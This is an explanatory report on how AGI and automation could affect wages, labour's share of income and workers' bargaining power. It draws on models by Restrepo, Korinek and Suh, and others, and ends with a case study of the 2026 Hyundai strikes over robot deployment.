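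Hendrickson gives a different reason to expect people to keep some work. As AI improves at every task, demand for compute rises and demand for labour falls, so wages drop relative to the price of compute until people are again cheaper than AI for some tasks. Hendrickson admits that comparative advantage would be little comfort if wages fell to subsistence, but expects cheap labour and rising incomes to encourage businesses to invent new work for people.

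The chains of tasks that Demirer and colleagues study are an exception, because a firm may give AI one step in a chain no matter how much better people are at that step.

### What Restrepo's model predicts

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out how wages would behave if AGI existed and compute kept growing without limit. Each kind of work can come from people, machines or both:

work done = human work + compute / α

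Here α is the amount of compute that replaces one unit of human work. AGI makes α finite for every kind of work, but α may still be so high that automation isn't worth the cost. If a task requires machinery, Restrepo counts energy together with compute.

The model divides work into two kinds. Output can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. Restrepo suggests this kind may include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, scientific research and national defence. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, such as hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics.

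Restrepo proves that machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, so only supplementary work can stay exclusively human. If some bottleneck work were left entirely to people, their limited numbers would hold back the rest of the economy, and the price of that work would rise until automating it was worthwhile, however much compute that took.

Restrepo argues that this result is consistent with Ricardo's theory, which doesn't require both people and AI to specialise, though it may seem to. When one trading partner is very large, it produces both goods and its own costs set their relative price. Adam already does this on a small scale, growing 7.5 bananas because Betty can't supply enough.

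In a competitive market with many producers like Adam, a banana would sell for four carrots, the number those producers give up to grow one. Betty's five bananas would then buy 20 carrots, a better deal than before. But she can never earn more than that, because Adam could grow 20 carrots himself in the quarter of a season that her bananas save him. If Adam becomes ten times as productive at both crops, a banana still sells for four carrots and Betty still earns 20.

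Restrepo's limit on wages works the same way:

highest wage = A × C

A is the output that one more unit of compute produces, and C is the compute needed to replicate a worker's skill in the most demanding work that skill can do. People who compete with AI in that work earn the full A × C. People doing supplementary work that machines have not taken over earn less, because higher pay would lead somebody to automate it. People still do this work partly because there are enough of them to keep the pay low.

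### From multiplying to adding

Before AGI, more compute can make workers more valuable because production needs both. After AGI, compute can do everything, so labour only adds to the total. A small example shows the effect on pay. An economy has 100 workers and two essential tasks, and output is the square root of the product of the amounts done of each. At first, compute can do only one task, and one unit of compute replaces one worker. AGI then lets compute do both tasks.

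| Units of compute | Output before AGI | Wage before AGI | Output after AGI | Wage after AGI | Labour's share after AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 5,050 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 500,050 | 0.5 | 0.01% |

Before AGI, once there are 100 units of compute, labour's share of income stays at 50% and wages rise as companies add more. After AGI, the wage stays at 0.5 because each worker does the work of exactly one unit of compute. If AGI arrives when there are 10,000 units, output rises fivefold and the wage falls by 90%.

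Refusing to work also has less effect after AGI. With 10,000 units of compute, a strike by all 100 workers would stop production completely before AGI but would only reduce output from 5,050 to 5,000 afterwards. Restrepo's title comes from this difference: "In the AGI world, we would not be missed."

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it. If they didn't, some of them could leave, form a community without AI and produce what they used to. But "before" here means an economy with no compute. In the table, the wage of 0.5 after AGI equals the wage in the top row, and is well below the 5 or 50 that workers earned when machines could do only half the work.

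Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make a similar objection in *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo's chapter. They doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They also question whether a society with very unequal wealth would keep paying people what their work adds to output, as Restrepo assumes.

The suddenness of pay changes depends on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that if firms have the algorithms but not enough compute, they automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If firms have plenty of compute but are waiting for better algorithms, wages can jump up or down with each advance. In that case, automating the last task a group of workers can do always cuts their pay, because they lose the premium they earned for being the only ones who could do it.

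Wages could still grow after AGI if AI also did scientific research. New technology would raise the output of every unit of compute and every hour of work. If technology improved by 5% a year while compute grew by 20%, wages would grow by 5% and output by about 25%. Wages could then double every 14 years while labour's share of income fell towards zero.

### How small could labour's share become?

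Restrepo gives an upper limit for labour's share once machines can do all the bottleneck work:

labour's share ≤ human compute / (machine compute + human compute)

Human compute is the amount of machine compute that could replicate everyone's work. Restrepo roughly gauges its size using estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. At the highest estimate, human compute for eight billion people is 8 × 10^27 operations a second.

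| Machine compute, in operations a second | Highest possible labour share |
|---|---|
| 10^21, Restrepo's figure for today | Almost 100% |
| 8 × 10^27 | 50% |
| 10^30 | 0.8% |

At today's level the limit has no practical effect. But if compute doubled every year, it would reach 8 × 10^27 in about 23 years, when the highest possible share would be 50%. Seven years later, that share would be 0.8%. Using the lowest estimate of the brain's capacity would bring the 50% point forward by less than seven years.

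Brain capacity is only a rough guide to how much compute it would take to replace a person. An AI system might need far less compute than a brain to handle insurance claims and far more to repair a roof. The limit also applies to wages' share of income, not to how much people are paid. Total wages could be the same whether they make up 0.8% of income or 50%, as in the table of 100 workers.

### Will difficult tasks run out?

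Restrepo assumes that machines will eventually be able to do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, compare that possibility with one in which some tasks always remain too difficult for machines. They rank tasks by how much compute each needs and ask whether there is an upper limit. The human brain's finite capacity suggests that there is. But if people chose never to automate certain jobs, such as those of judges, the effect on wages would be the same as if machines couldn't do them.

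In their model, wages can collapse before machines can do everything. Workers remain scarce, and earn more than machines, only as long as:

capital / labour > automated tasks / remaining tasks

A unit of capital here is enough machinery to replace one worker at an automated task. If machines can do 90% of tasks, the economy needs more than nine of these units per worker to keep wages above what a machine earns. With fewer, there are too many workers for the remaining 10% of tasks, so some take automated work and everyone's pay falls to what a machine earns. In one example with ten units per worker, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall 85% by the time machines can do 91%.

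Automation therefore lowers wages if it gets ahead of investment in machines. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, capital eventually grows by 18% a year. Their formulas then give these results for an economy in which difficult tasks never run out:

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run growth in wages |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
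| More than 18% | None, after wages collapse |

Faster automation is good for wages until the rate reaches 9% a year, because it puts the growing stock of machines to use. Above that rate, it displaces workers faster than new machines raise the value of the remaining work.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* includes simulations of four possible futures:

| Scenario | Are some tasks always too difficult? | What happens to wages |
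|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Yes | Rise steadily, with output growing about 2% a year |
| AGI within 20 years | No | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| AGI within 5 years | No | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Sudden burst of automation | Yes | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

After the collapse, wages are about 64% below their starting level. In the two AGI scenarios they stay there, while output goes on to grow 18% a year. In the sudden-burst scenario, companies eventually build enough machines to make workers scarce again.

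Korinek and Suh also test what would happen if a government slowed automation to keep wages growing. In the 20-year scenario, it would have to intervene from about year 14. Wages would then rise indefinitely instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but would eventually produce only a tiny fraction of what full automation would allow.

All of this assumes that someone keeps paying for new machines. Korinek and Suh treat the whole economy as one household that earns both wages and profits, so a fall in wages doesn't by itself reduce saving. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) separates workers' savings from those of the owners of capital and AI. In its model, rapid automation can undermine itself by cutting the wages that help finance it. This stops being a constraint at what the paper calls breakaway, the point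 where the owners' savings can cover all the investment. After breakaway, total pay may shrink as jobs disappear, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

Forecasts for the next few years are less extreme. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the period to 2030. In its most disruptive scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed. In its mildest scenario, AI raises unemployment by only a tenth of a percentage point.

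### Land, energy and wages below subsistence

People need land and energy whether or not they need compute. The researcher Matthew Barnett argues that competition for scarce resources like these could push wages below subsistence, the amount a person needs to survive. The argument uses a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

L is all labour, including work done by AI, K is capital and A now stands for the general level of technology. If *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, doubling both labour and capital less than doubles output, because there is no more land than before. The wage is what one more unit of labour adds:

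wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

With *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.3, land and other fixed resources earn the remaining 10% of income. The table shows what happens as AI systems and machines multiply:

| Labour and capital | Output | Wage | Rent on land | Technology needed to keep the wage level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7.9 times | −21% | 7.9 times | 1.26 times |
| 1,000 times | 501 times | −50% | 501 times | 2 times |

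Doubling A, the level of technology, would offset the effect on wages of a thousandfold increase in labour and capital. If AI speeds up research, technology could easily improve by more than that, and wages would rise. Rent is a bigger problem for people who own no land. The doubling of technology that holds the wage steady also doubles rent, which ends up about 1,000 times as high as at the start. These people could afford as many manufactured goods as before, but only a thousandth as much land.

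How far wages fall depends on the share of income that goes to fixed resources. Suppose wages start at ten times subsistence and technology doesn't improve. If fixed resources earn 10% of income, labour and capital have to grow ten-billionfold before wages reach subsistence. If they earn 30%, growth of about 2,000-fold is enough. Wages could also start much closer to subsistence if they had already collapsed because workers were no longer scarce.

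Competition for land can also keep people out of work despite their comparative advantage. Suppose a field brings in 20 carrots if Betty farms it and 80 if a machine does, and the machine costs 10 carrots to run. A landowner can charge the machine's operator up to 70 carrots in rent but Betty no more than 20, so Betty has nowhere to grow bananas even though she still has a comparative advantage in them.

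Horses lost their work in a similar way. They kept a comparative advantage in pulling things, but motor vehicles made better use of the urban land and human attention that horses needed. Smith still included this comparison as the most worrying objection when republishing *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Why humans are probably not headed for the glue factory* replies that the comparison works only if AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. That is a fair objection to applying the comparison today, but Smith's argument starts by assuming that AI will be better at everything.

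Smith's optimism therefore depends on a limit on AI that doesn't also limit people. Chip manufacturing may be such a limit, because the cost of a new factory has doubled roughly every four years while energy prices have changed little. AI would then be held back by a shortage of chips, which people don't need. If chips became easy to make, AI could take the energy and land people need. In the 2026 version, Smith calls for some legal limit on the resources data centres use, and expects most governments to act before people starve.

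Restrepo concedes that scarce resources undermine the proof that workers gain, because a community without AI would have to compete for land and energy. But AI could help expand the supply of both. Restrepo argues that even if it didn't, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. If wages fell, people who own some of these resources could still be better off, but those who live only on wages would lose.

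Korinek and Suh find that fixed resources can also disrupt the business-as-usual scenario. Scarce minerals or land eventually make it unprofitable to keep adding machines, so investment can no longer keep up with automation. In their simulation, when these resources earn 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years workers earn no more than machines, even though some tasks always remain too difficult to automate. The simulation leaves out improvements in technology, which could delay or prevent the fall in wages.

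### Could the shift take much longer?

Thompson and colleagues question whether compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Annual improvements in microprocessor performance slowed from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, as chip components approached the size of atoms. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips, but they have limits too. If both kinds of improvement ran out, companies would have to pay twice as much for twice the compute, and people might remain cheaper for a long time. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer vision that found human workers would still be cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

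Their other main example is already out of date. In 2025 the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, was 16%, compared with an average of 62% for people. ARC Prize, which runs the test, has since scored OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8%. Slow progress in chips is therefore a better reason to expect a delay than a lack of reasoning ability.

People might also keep work by cooperating. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, give the example of coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the opposite scores. Because a weak skill holds back the whole job, each person working alone has an overall competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both reaches 5. An AI system that scored 4 at both tasks would outperform each person working alone, but not the team, provided it was no better at coordinating than they were.

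That advantage ends if AI becomes better than the specialists at their own tasks. It could also end suddenly if AI systems learn to work together so well that their firms become more productive as they grow. Competition between firms could then eliminate human jobs faster than replacing individual workers would. Imas and colleagues agree with Restrepo that people lose their scarcity premium when companies can copy expertise for the price of compute. In their example of an economy without AI, coders earn about six times what they would get by not working, because no one can produce more coders.

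Catalini and colleagues dispute Restrepo's claim that growth could depend on compute alone, because they expect the need for human checking to limit growth. They warn that unchecked AI could produce output that looks valuable while damaging the economy. But AGI would by definition be able to do the checking too, so the disagreement is about whether AI will become that capable.

In Bara's model of physical work, which builds on Restrepo's, people keep an essential, or bottleneck, physical task if replacing them would take more compute than the economy will ever have, or if no amount would be enough. In Bara's example, output is the square root of the product of cognitive and physical work. Labour's share then settles at 50% while only people can do the physical work. Replacing the example's one billion hours of human work a year takes 10^30 operations a year. If compute stopped growing before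 it reached that level, people would keep the work and the 50% share permanently.

If compute keeps growing, Bara has physical automation starting after about 92 years and labour's share reaching zero by year 100. That fall is too sudden. Restrepo's formula gives a share of about 17% in year 100, because people would still be doing some of the physical work at a wage that no longer rises. The share would then keep falling as compute grew.

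During the long period before physical work is automated, people would have far more than half of the income at stake. Because Bara multiplies the two kinds of work together, output would fall almost to zero if nobody did the physical half, no matter how much compute was available for the rest.

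## When does being needed give workers bargaining power?

The physical workers in Bara's economy have power over production only as a group, because output would hardly change if one of them refused to work. Economists analyse such situations as bargaining over a surplus, which is what the two sides gain by working together instead of taking their outside options.

Suppose a mechanic keeps a machine running and it earns its owner $500 a day. Without the mechanic, the owner could run it slowly and earn $100, and the mechanic could earn $200 in another job. They have $500 between them if they agree and $300 if they don't, so the surplus is $200. The agreed wage is the mechanic's outside option plus a share of that surplus:

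w = o + β × (v − r − o)

Here w is the wage, o the worker's outside option, v what the two produce together, r what the employer would earn without the worker, and β the worker's share of the surplus. If the mechanic and the owner split the surplus evenly, β is 0.5 and the mechanic earns $300. Suppose the owner could now buy a repair robot and make $200 a day without the mechanic. The surplus falls to $100 and the wage to $250, even if the owner never buys the robot.

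Economists can't observe β directly, but they can estimate how a surplus was divided. Rubens found that coal employers' share of their industry's surplus rose from a third in 1890 to almost half by 1902, at the expense of the miners and their union.

### Who gets what when several parties bargain

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, extends this reasoning to more than two parties. A party's Shapley value is the amount its arrival adds to output when the parties join one at a time, averaged over all possible orders of joining.

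Suppose a workshop's output is worth 1, and each person's share is the average of what they add across all the orders in which people could join. With one owner and one essential worker, whoever joins second adds the whole 1, so each gets 1/2. With two interchangeable workers, only one of whom the owner needs, there are six possible orders. The owner adds 1 in the four orders where a worker is already there, and so gets 2/3. Each worker adds 1 only when the owner joins first and that worker joins second, which happens in one order out of six, so each worker gets 1/6.

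| Who bargains | Owner gets | Workers get |
|---|---|---|
| One essential worker | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two interchangeable workers | 2/3 | 1/6 each |
| The same two workers as one union | 1/2 | 1/2 together |
| Two workers, both essential | 1/3 | 1/3 each |
| One worker whom a machine could replace at cost c | 1 − c/2 | c/2 |

A union raises the two interchangeable workers' combined share from 1/3 to 1/2 because the owner can no longer replace one with the other. With ten interchangeable workers and no union, the owner would get 10/11 and each worker less than 1%. But two workers who are both essential get 2/3 between them when they bargain separately and only 1/2 as a union, because each can already stop production alone.

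Real negotiations don't follow a random order of joining, so the result needs support from a realistic bargaining process. Brügemann and co-authors found that a well-known model of a firm bargaining with its workers doesn't produce Shapley values, because workers who bargain early get more than those who bargain later. They designed a simple bargaining game that does produce Shapley values.

The last row of the table assumes that c is less than 1. The owner could make 1 − c with the machine, so the worker adds only c, and they split that. *Worked Examples of Shapley Values*, an online essay, points out that the workers' other job opportunities matter too. If the worker could earn x elsewhere, and x is less than c, the result becomes:

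worker's pay = (x + c) / 2

The value of the output no longer affects the wage. A worker who could earn 0.1 elsewhere, and whom a machine could replace for 0.3, gets 0.2. If output doubles while those two figures stay the same, the worker still gets 0.2. Restrepo's limit on wages similarly depends on the cost of replicating the work.

### What the employer loses by waiting

As with the power station certifiers, the cost of replacing workers includes the output lost before the replacement is running. If a plant earns $1 million a week and a machine to do the strikers' work costs $2 million, replacing them costs $14 million if installation takes twelve weeks and $3 million if it takes one. The workers therefore have almost five times as much to bargain over when installation takes twelve weeks.

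Even essential workers can lose a strike if they run out of money first. A factory with eight weeks of finished goods in stock loses no sales during a six-week strike. The even splits in the table assume that both sides can wait equally long, but workers with rent to pay usually can't wait as long as their employer unless they have savings, a strike fund or other work.

*Determinants of US Labor Disputes* (1994) supports this with evidence from contract negotiations between 1970 and 1989. Strikes were more common when unemployment was low or when inflation had eroded pay under the previous contract, though both patterns were weaker after 1981. Unions could also hold out by working under the expired contract while they negotiated.

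Workers have the most bargaining power when their task is essential, replacing them is slow or expensive, they act together, and they can hold out longer than their employer. Being weak on one of these conditions can cancel the advantage of the others.

### Why a small share of costs can help

A group's bargaining power also depends on how many jobs it would lose by winning higher pay. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Marshall used the example of a plasterers' strike. Builders want plasterers only because customers want houses. When a strike reduces the number of new houses, each one sells for more, while bricks and carpenters cost no more. The difference between the price of a house and its other costs is the most that builders can offer the plasterers.

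Marshall gave four conditions under which a shortage of one kind of work could raise its price a great deal:

- Employers have no good substitute at a moderate price.
- Customers would rather pay much more for the product than go without it.
- The workers' pay is a small part of the product's total cost.
- Other suppliers would accept much less rather than stand idle.

The last condition could matter in an automated factory. If its robots are useless for anything else, their owner may accept a much lower return to keep them running, which leaves more money for the remaining workers.

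Workers have more bargaining power when their wages are a small share of a product's cost, because customers barely notice the pay rise. If plasterers' wages are 4% of the cost of a house, a 50% rise adds 2% to the total. If their wages are 60% of the cost, the same rise adds 30% and far fewer people buy houses.

The economist John Hicks later found an exception. As Peirson (1988), in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*, explains, a small share helps only if customers can give up the product more easily than employers can replace the workers. A standard formula shows why, provided that the prices of other inputs stay the same:

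percentage of jobs lost for each 1% rise in pay = (1 − s) × σ + s × η

Here s is the workers' share of costs, σ measures how easily employers can replace them, and η is the percentage fall in sales when the product's price rises by 1%. The table shows the jobs lost after a 10% pay rise, with illustrative values:

| | Workers are 5% of costs | Workers are 60% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to replace (σ = 0.2), customers have alternatives (η = 2) | 3% | 13% |
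| Easy to replace (σ = 2), customers have few alternatives (η = 0.2) | 19% | 9% |

A small share of costs therefore protects workers against customers' reactions, but better robots can take that protection away by making the workers easier to replace.

Unions appear to take such limits into account. *Labor Demand Elasticities*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of New York City's garment workers, whose union historically kept its wage demands moderate because employers could turn to cheaper workers in the South or abroad. The chapter's estimates suggest that a firm that has to raise pay by 10% typically cuts employment by close to 10% in the long run. The initial cut is only about half as large, so workers can win a raise long before they know how many jobs will be lost as a result.

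### Power from position and from organisation

In sociology, *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (Wright, 2000) distinguishes structural power, which workers have because of their place in the economy, from associational power, which they gain by forming unions, parties and other organisations. In the Shapley example, forming a union gives the two interchangeable workers associational power, so they get more even though their place in production hasn't changed.

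*The Power Resources Approach* (Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster, 2018) explains how the sociologist Beverly Silver further divides structural power into marketplace and workplace bargaining power. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when their skills are scarce, unemployment is low or they can live on other income. They have workplace bargaining power when stopping their work causes much larger losses elsewhere. Workers in tightly linked production for export, such as at Hyundai's car plants and Samsung's chip factories, have a lot of workplace bargaining power.

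The historian John Womack argues that workers' bargaining power lies where parts of production meet: "Wherever things connect, that's where they're materially weakest" (quoted in Moody's *In Search of Worker Strategy*, 2023). A port crane operator may be no more skilled than a warehouse worker inland, but can hold up many more goods.

Organisation can partly make up for workers' weak bargaining position and give employers a reason to cooperate. Wright argues that employers lose as workers' organisations grow from a low level, but that beyond some point further growth benefits employers. Strong unions can help organise training, for instance, and their members may accept new technology more readily because their jobs are secure. Employers would have less use for this cooperation if they needed very few workers.

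Automation can weaken unions even without a dispute. Using data from 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018, *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots. Employment there had moved from industries with a strong tradition of union membership to industries without one. Membership did not clearly decline within the exposed industries.

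### How high pay encourages automation

Workers who use their bargaining power to raise their pay also give employers more reason to replace them. Suppose a union has raised pay to $30 an hour, its members could earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine could do the same work for $25 an hour. The employer saves $5 an hour by automating, but the economy as a whole loses $5, because the machine costs $25 and frees an hour of labour worth only $20 elsewhere.

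Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, call the extra $10 a rent. It may come from bargaining, licensing rules or an employer's wish to motivate staff, but not from scarce skills or dangerous conditions. They estimate that between 1980 and 2016 automation pushed American workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than those workers could have earned elsewhere. The losses were largest among the better-paid members of the affected groups, as one would expect if firms were targeting rents.

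Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimate that this targeting cancelled 60–90% of the productivity gains from automation. That figure depends on their model, in which rents don't shrink when machines get cheaper. If workers can accept lower pay to keep their jobs, employers have less reason to replace them.

*Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing similar American manufacturers on either side of state borders between 1992 and 2021. A 10% higher minimum wage raised the likelihood of adopting robots by about 8% relative to the average. Employers therefore turn to robots even when a law, rather than workers' bargaining, raises pay.

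Falling wages can slow automation because firms then save less by replacing workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) includes this effect in its model but finds that it does little to help workers. Those who keep their jobs this way may earn little more than the cost of the AI that could replace them.

Strikes have a similar effect because they make human work less reliable as well as more expensive. In January 2016, dockworkers stopped the Port of Rotterdam for 24 hours to protest against automation plans. The port handled more than 13% of the containers entering the European Union by sea, so the workers had a strong position. After more strikes, they won temporary job guarantees, lasting into 2020, but let the automation go ahead, according to Parker (2022) in *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation*.

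Under American law, employers can hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over pay, but the courts haven't settled whether they can permanently automate the strikers' jobs. Gantt argues in *Automation as Retaliation* that employers should have to prove they had a legitimate business reason for automating. Even under that rule, an employer could try to argue that the strike itself had made people more expensive than machines.

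### When the threat of automation is enough

The mechanic in the first example lost $50 a day because the owner could have bought a robot, even though the owner never did. Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, built a model of the American economy around this effect. In the model, employers and workers have to search for each other, which is costly, so there is a range of wages that both would accept. Being able to automate an unfilled job strengthens the employer's bargaining position within that range.

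Leduc and Liu fitted the model to data from 1985 to 2018 on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity. Labour's share of income fell from about 63% in 2000 to 56% in 2018. In their model, it would have fallen only to about 59.5% if automation had stayed at its long-run average, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019). Automation would therefore explain about half of the fall.

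In the model, automation raises employment while holding down pay. Firms advertise more jobs because they can use a robot if they don't find a worker. Automation also becomes more attractive in a boom, when workers would normally be in the best position to ask for higher pay. A country could therefore have both low unemployment and weak wage growth, as the United States did in the 2010s.

The 59.5% is a result of the model, and it combines the threat of automation with automation that took place. Unions also declined over the same period, and employers outsourced more work. Studies that try to isolate the threat have found smaller or more mixed effects:

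- Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, found that American workers in jobs that were easier to automate earned less even where employers had not automated them. The effect was larger where unions were stronger.
- Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, found that exposure to robots increased German manufacturers' power over workers in routine jobs, but only in parts of East Germany with weaker unions.
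- In French manufacturing, the use of information technology had little effect on workers' bargaining power, according to a study by Mengano that Byambasuren cites.

The American and German results on unions may both be right, though they seem to conflict, because Arnoud measured wages and Byambasuren measured the gap between workers' pay and what they add to revenue. Unionised workers may have more pay to lose when a threat appears, and workers without a strong union may have less protection against an employer who uses the threat.

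The threat of automation can also raise some wages. Byambasuren describes research on American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, when motor trucks first appeared. Young people avoided a trade that looked doomed, so employers had to pay more to attract those who still entered it. Workers in a threatened trade can thus become scarce before automation arrives, at least for a while.

Worker representation may help workers after machines are installed. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (2025) found that German works councils, which represent employees within a plant, reduced the risk that existing workers would leave or lose their jobs when the plant adopted robots.

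### Which remaining workers would have bargaining power?

**Performers and carers** are hard for machines to replace because their customers want a person, but other people can still replace them. A singer with devoted fans is much like the single essential worker, while a background musician is closer to one of the two interchangeable ones. Unions can narrow that difference, although a strike by performers stops only performances. Gantt notes that actors and screenwriters have already won protections against AI.

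A strike by carers would be more serious, but many of the losses would fall on patients and families instead of the employer. A public hospital might even save on wages. Carers may therefore have to rely on public sympathy, which Schmalz and colleagues describe as a source of power for workers in weak positions. Today a nursery strike also keeps parents from their jobs, but that would cost employers much less if they no longer needed most of those parents.

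**Repair crews** could affect production far more, depending on what breaks. Suppose a company has 1,000 robots and 1% of the working ones fail each week. After ten weeks without repairs, about a tenth would be out of service, and a company with 100 spares would have lost no production. A broken power line or network connection could stop all 1,000 at once. Crews who maintain these lines and connections probably have the strongest bargaining position of any group discussed here, because their sites are varied and robots would be slow to take over the work. They would lose that position if engineers built enough backup lines.

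**People who check AI's work** can hold up everything that needs their approval, as long as the employer won't release it unchecked. Suppose 10% of reports contain a mistake and each mistake costs the firm $500. Releasing a report unchecked costs $50 on average, so the firm would pay at most $50 to have it checked, however valuable the report is. Checkers would have more power in a hospital, where a mistake could kill someone. But checkers may find it hard to act together if the work is online and qualified people in other countries can do it.

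**Legally reserved roles** meet most of Marshall's conditions. The employer has no lawful substitute, and the wages may be a tiny part of total costs. Employers can still reduce the number of people they need. New York State requires a lifeguard at every public swimming pool, but *Labor Demand Elasticities* points out that cities could respond to higher pay by building fewer, larger pools. Employers could also try to get the law changed, though that takes time and political effort. An engineer whose signature a power station needs could stop production immediately by striking, but the loss of electricity would give legislators an urgent reason to remove the requirement.

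### Why good pay can come with little power

A wage in a competitive market reflects what one more hour of work is worth. A general strike takes away all the hours, so the loss can be much larger or smaller than the total wages for those hours.

Trammell's first model of human-intrinsic goods shows how large the difference could be between what people spend on human work and what they would lose without it. When K, the quantity of machine goods, is 10, people spend 99% of their money on human work. Yet machine goods provide 10.0 units of satisfaction and human work only 0.6. If all workers stopped working, the population would lose about 6% of its total satisfaction and could still live comfortably.

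The power station certifiers are in the opposite position. They receive a small share of income but can stop everything. They could raise their pay by forming a union, but the higher pay would give the owners a new reason to spend money on replacing them.

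## What did workers win in recent disputes over AI and robots?

In 2026, workers at Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, tried to use their bargaining power before robots could weaken it. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which develops the Atlas humanoid robot. Hyundai plans to use Atlas at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028, and later in its other factories.

Hyundai Motor's union wanted guaranteed employment and working conditions whatever the company did with AI. It also wanted a bonus worth 30% of the previous year's net profit, or more than 3 trillion won (about $2 billion), according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*. The union said that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement". Its demand that the company get workers' consent before investing in new technologies or new cars, reported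 in The Straits Times' *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026), would have given workers a veto over those investments.

Members backed a strike in June. Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, reports that 92% of 39,668 members voted for it, while Lee reports more than 86% of roughly 40,000. Both percentages could be right if 92% is the share of votes cast and 86% is the share of all members, which would put turnout at about 94%.

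### Sixty hours of strikes

Between 13 July and 21 August the union called 15 strikes totalling 60 hours, ending with its first full-day strike in ten years. Hyundai runs two shifts, so its production lines lost about 120 hours. Industry sources estimated the loss at 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) puts lost sales at only "more than 1 trillion won". The higher figure fits the vehicle count better, at about 42 million won, or $30,000, per vehicle. Neither figure measures lost profit, because Hyundai also saved on parts and wages and could build some of the vehicles later.

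The two sides reached a tentative settlement on 25 August:

| What the union wanted | What it got |
|---|---|
| A veto over robots | Information about new projects and a promise to respond jointly to changes in the industry |
| Guaranteed employment despite AI | Talks about employment when the company starts new businesses, and 500 new technical workers by the end of 2028 |
| A bonus of 30% of net profit | 400% of monthly base pay, 12.7 million won and 15 shares each |
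| A higher retirement age | A rise from 60 to 65 if the law changes |

Base pay also rose by 100,000 won a month. The union estimated that the whole package was worth about 40 million won per member, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결* (2026). Across all members, that comes to about 1.6 trillion won, roughly half of what the bonus demand alone would have cost. The company also dropped ten legal actions for damages against the union that had made striking riskier.

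Reuters saw the agreement, and its report, *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (AsiaOne, 2026), describes the robot clause only as a commitment to discuss employment. That is far weaker than a veto, because Hyundai can hold the discussions and then install the robots anyway. Hyundai also says the union accepted that robotics and physical AI (AI that controls machines) are essential to the company's future.

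권 and 황 (2026) describe the deal in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용* as closer to a trade between the pace of automation and job security. But the published terms set no limit on the pace. The 500 new jobs equal 1.3% of the union's membership, and Hyundai's workforce could still shrink after it filled them if more than 500 workers retired.

### Did the strikes make a difference?

The strikes may have added little to the robot clause. On 6 July, a week before the first strike, the business newspaper Edaily reported that the two sides were already close to a special agreement on consulting the union about AI, batteries and how factories are run.

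Kia, Hyundai's sister company, reached its own tentative deal on the same day without a strike, which makes it even harder to say what the Hyundai strikes won. According to *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의* (홍, 2026), Kia's workers were to receive the same rise in base pay as Hyundai's and the same total in bonuses, 400% of base pay plus 12.7 million won. They were also to receive 47 shares in their own company and a joint pledge to work towards secure employment. They lost no pay to get this deal, but they may have benefited from the Hyundai strikes, because Kia's managers had just seen what a dispute could cost.

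Hyundai's workers ratified their settlement without much enthusiasm. Of the union's 39,638 members, 31,166 voted, and 61.55% of those approved it, according to *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결* (최, 2026). Yes votes therefore came from only 48.4% of all members. The Korea Times wrongly gave the union's membership as 400,000, probably by adding a zero.

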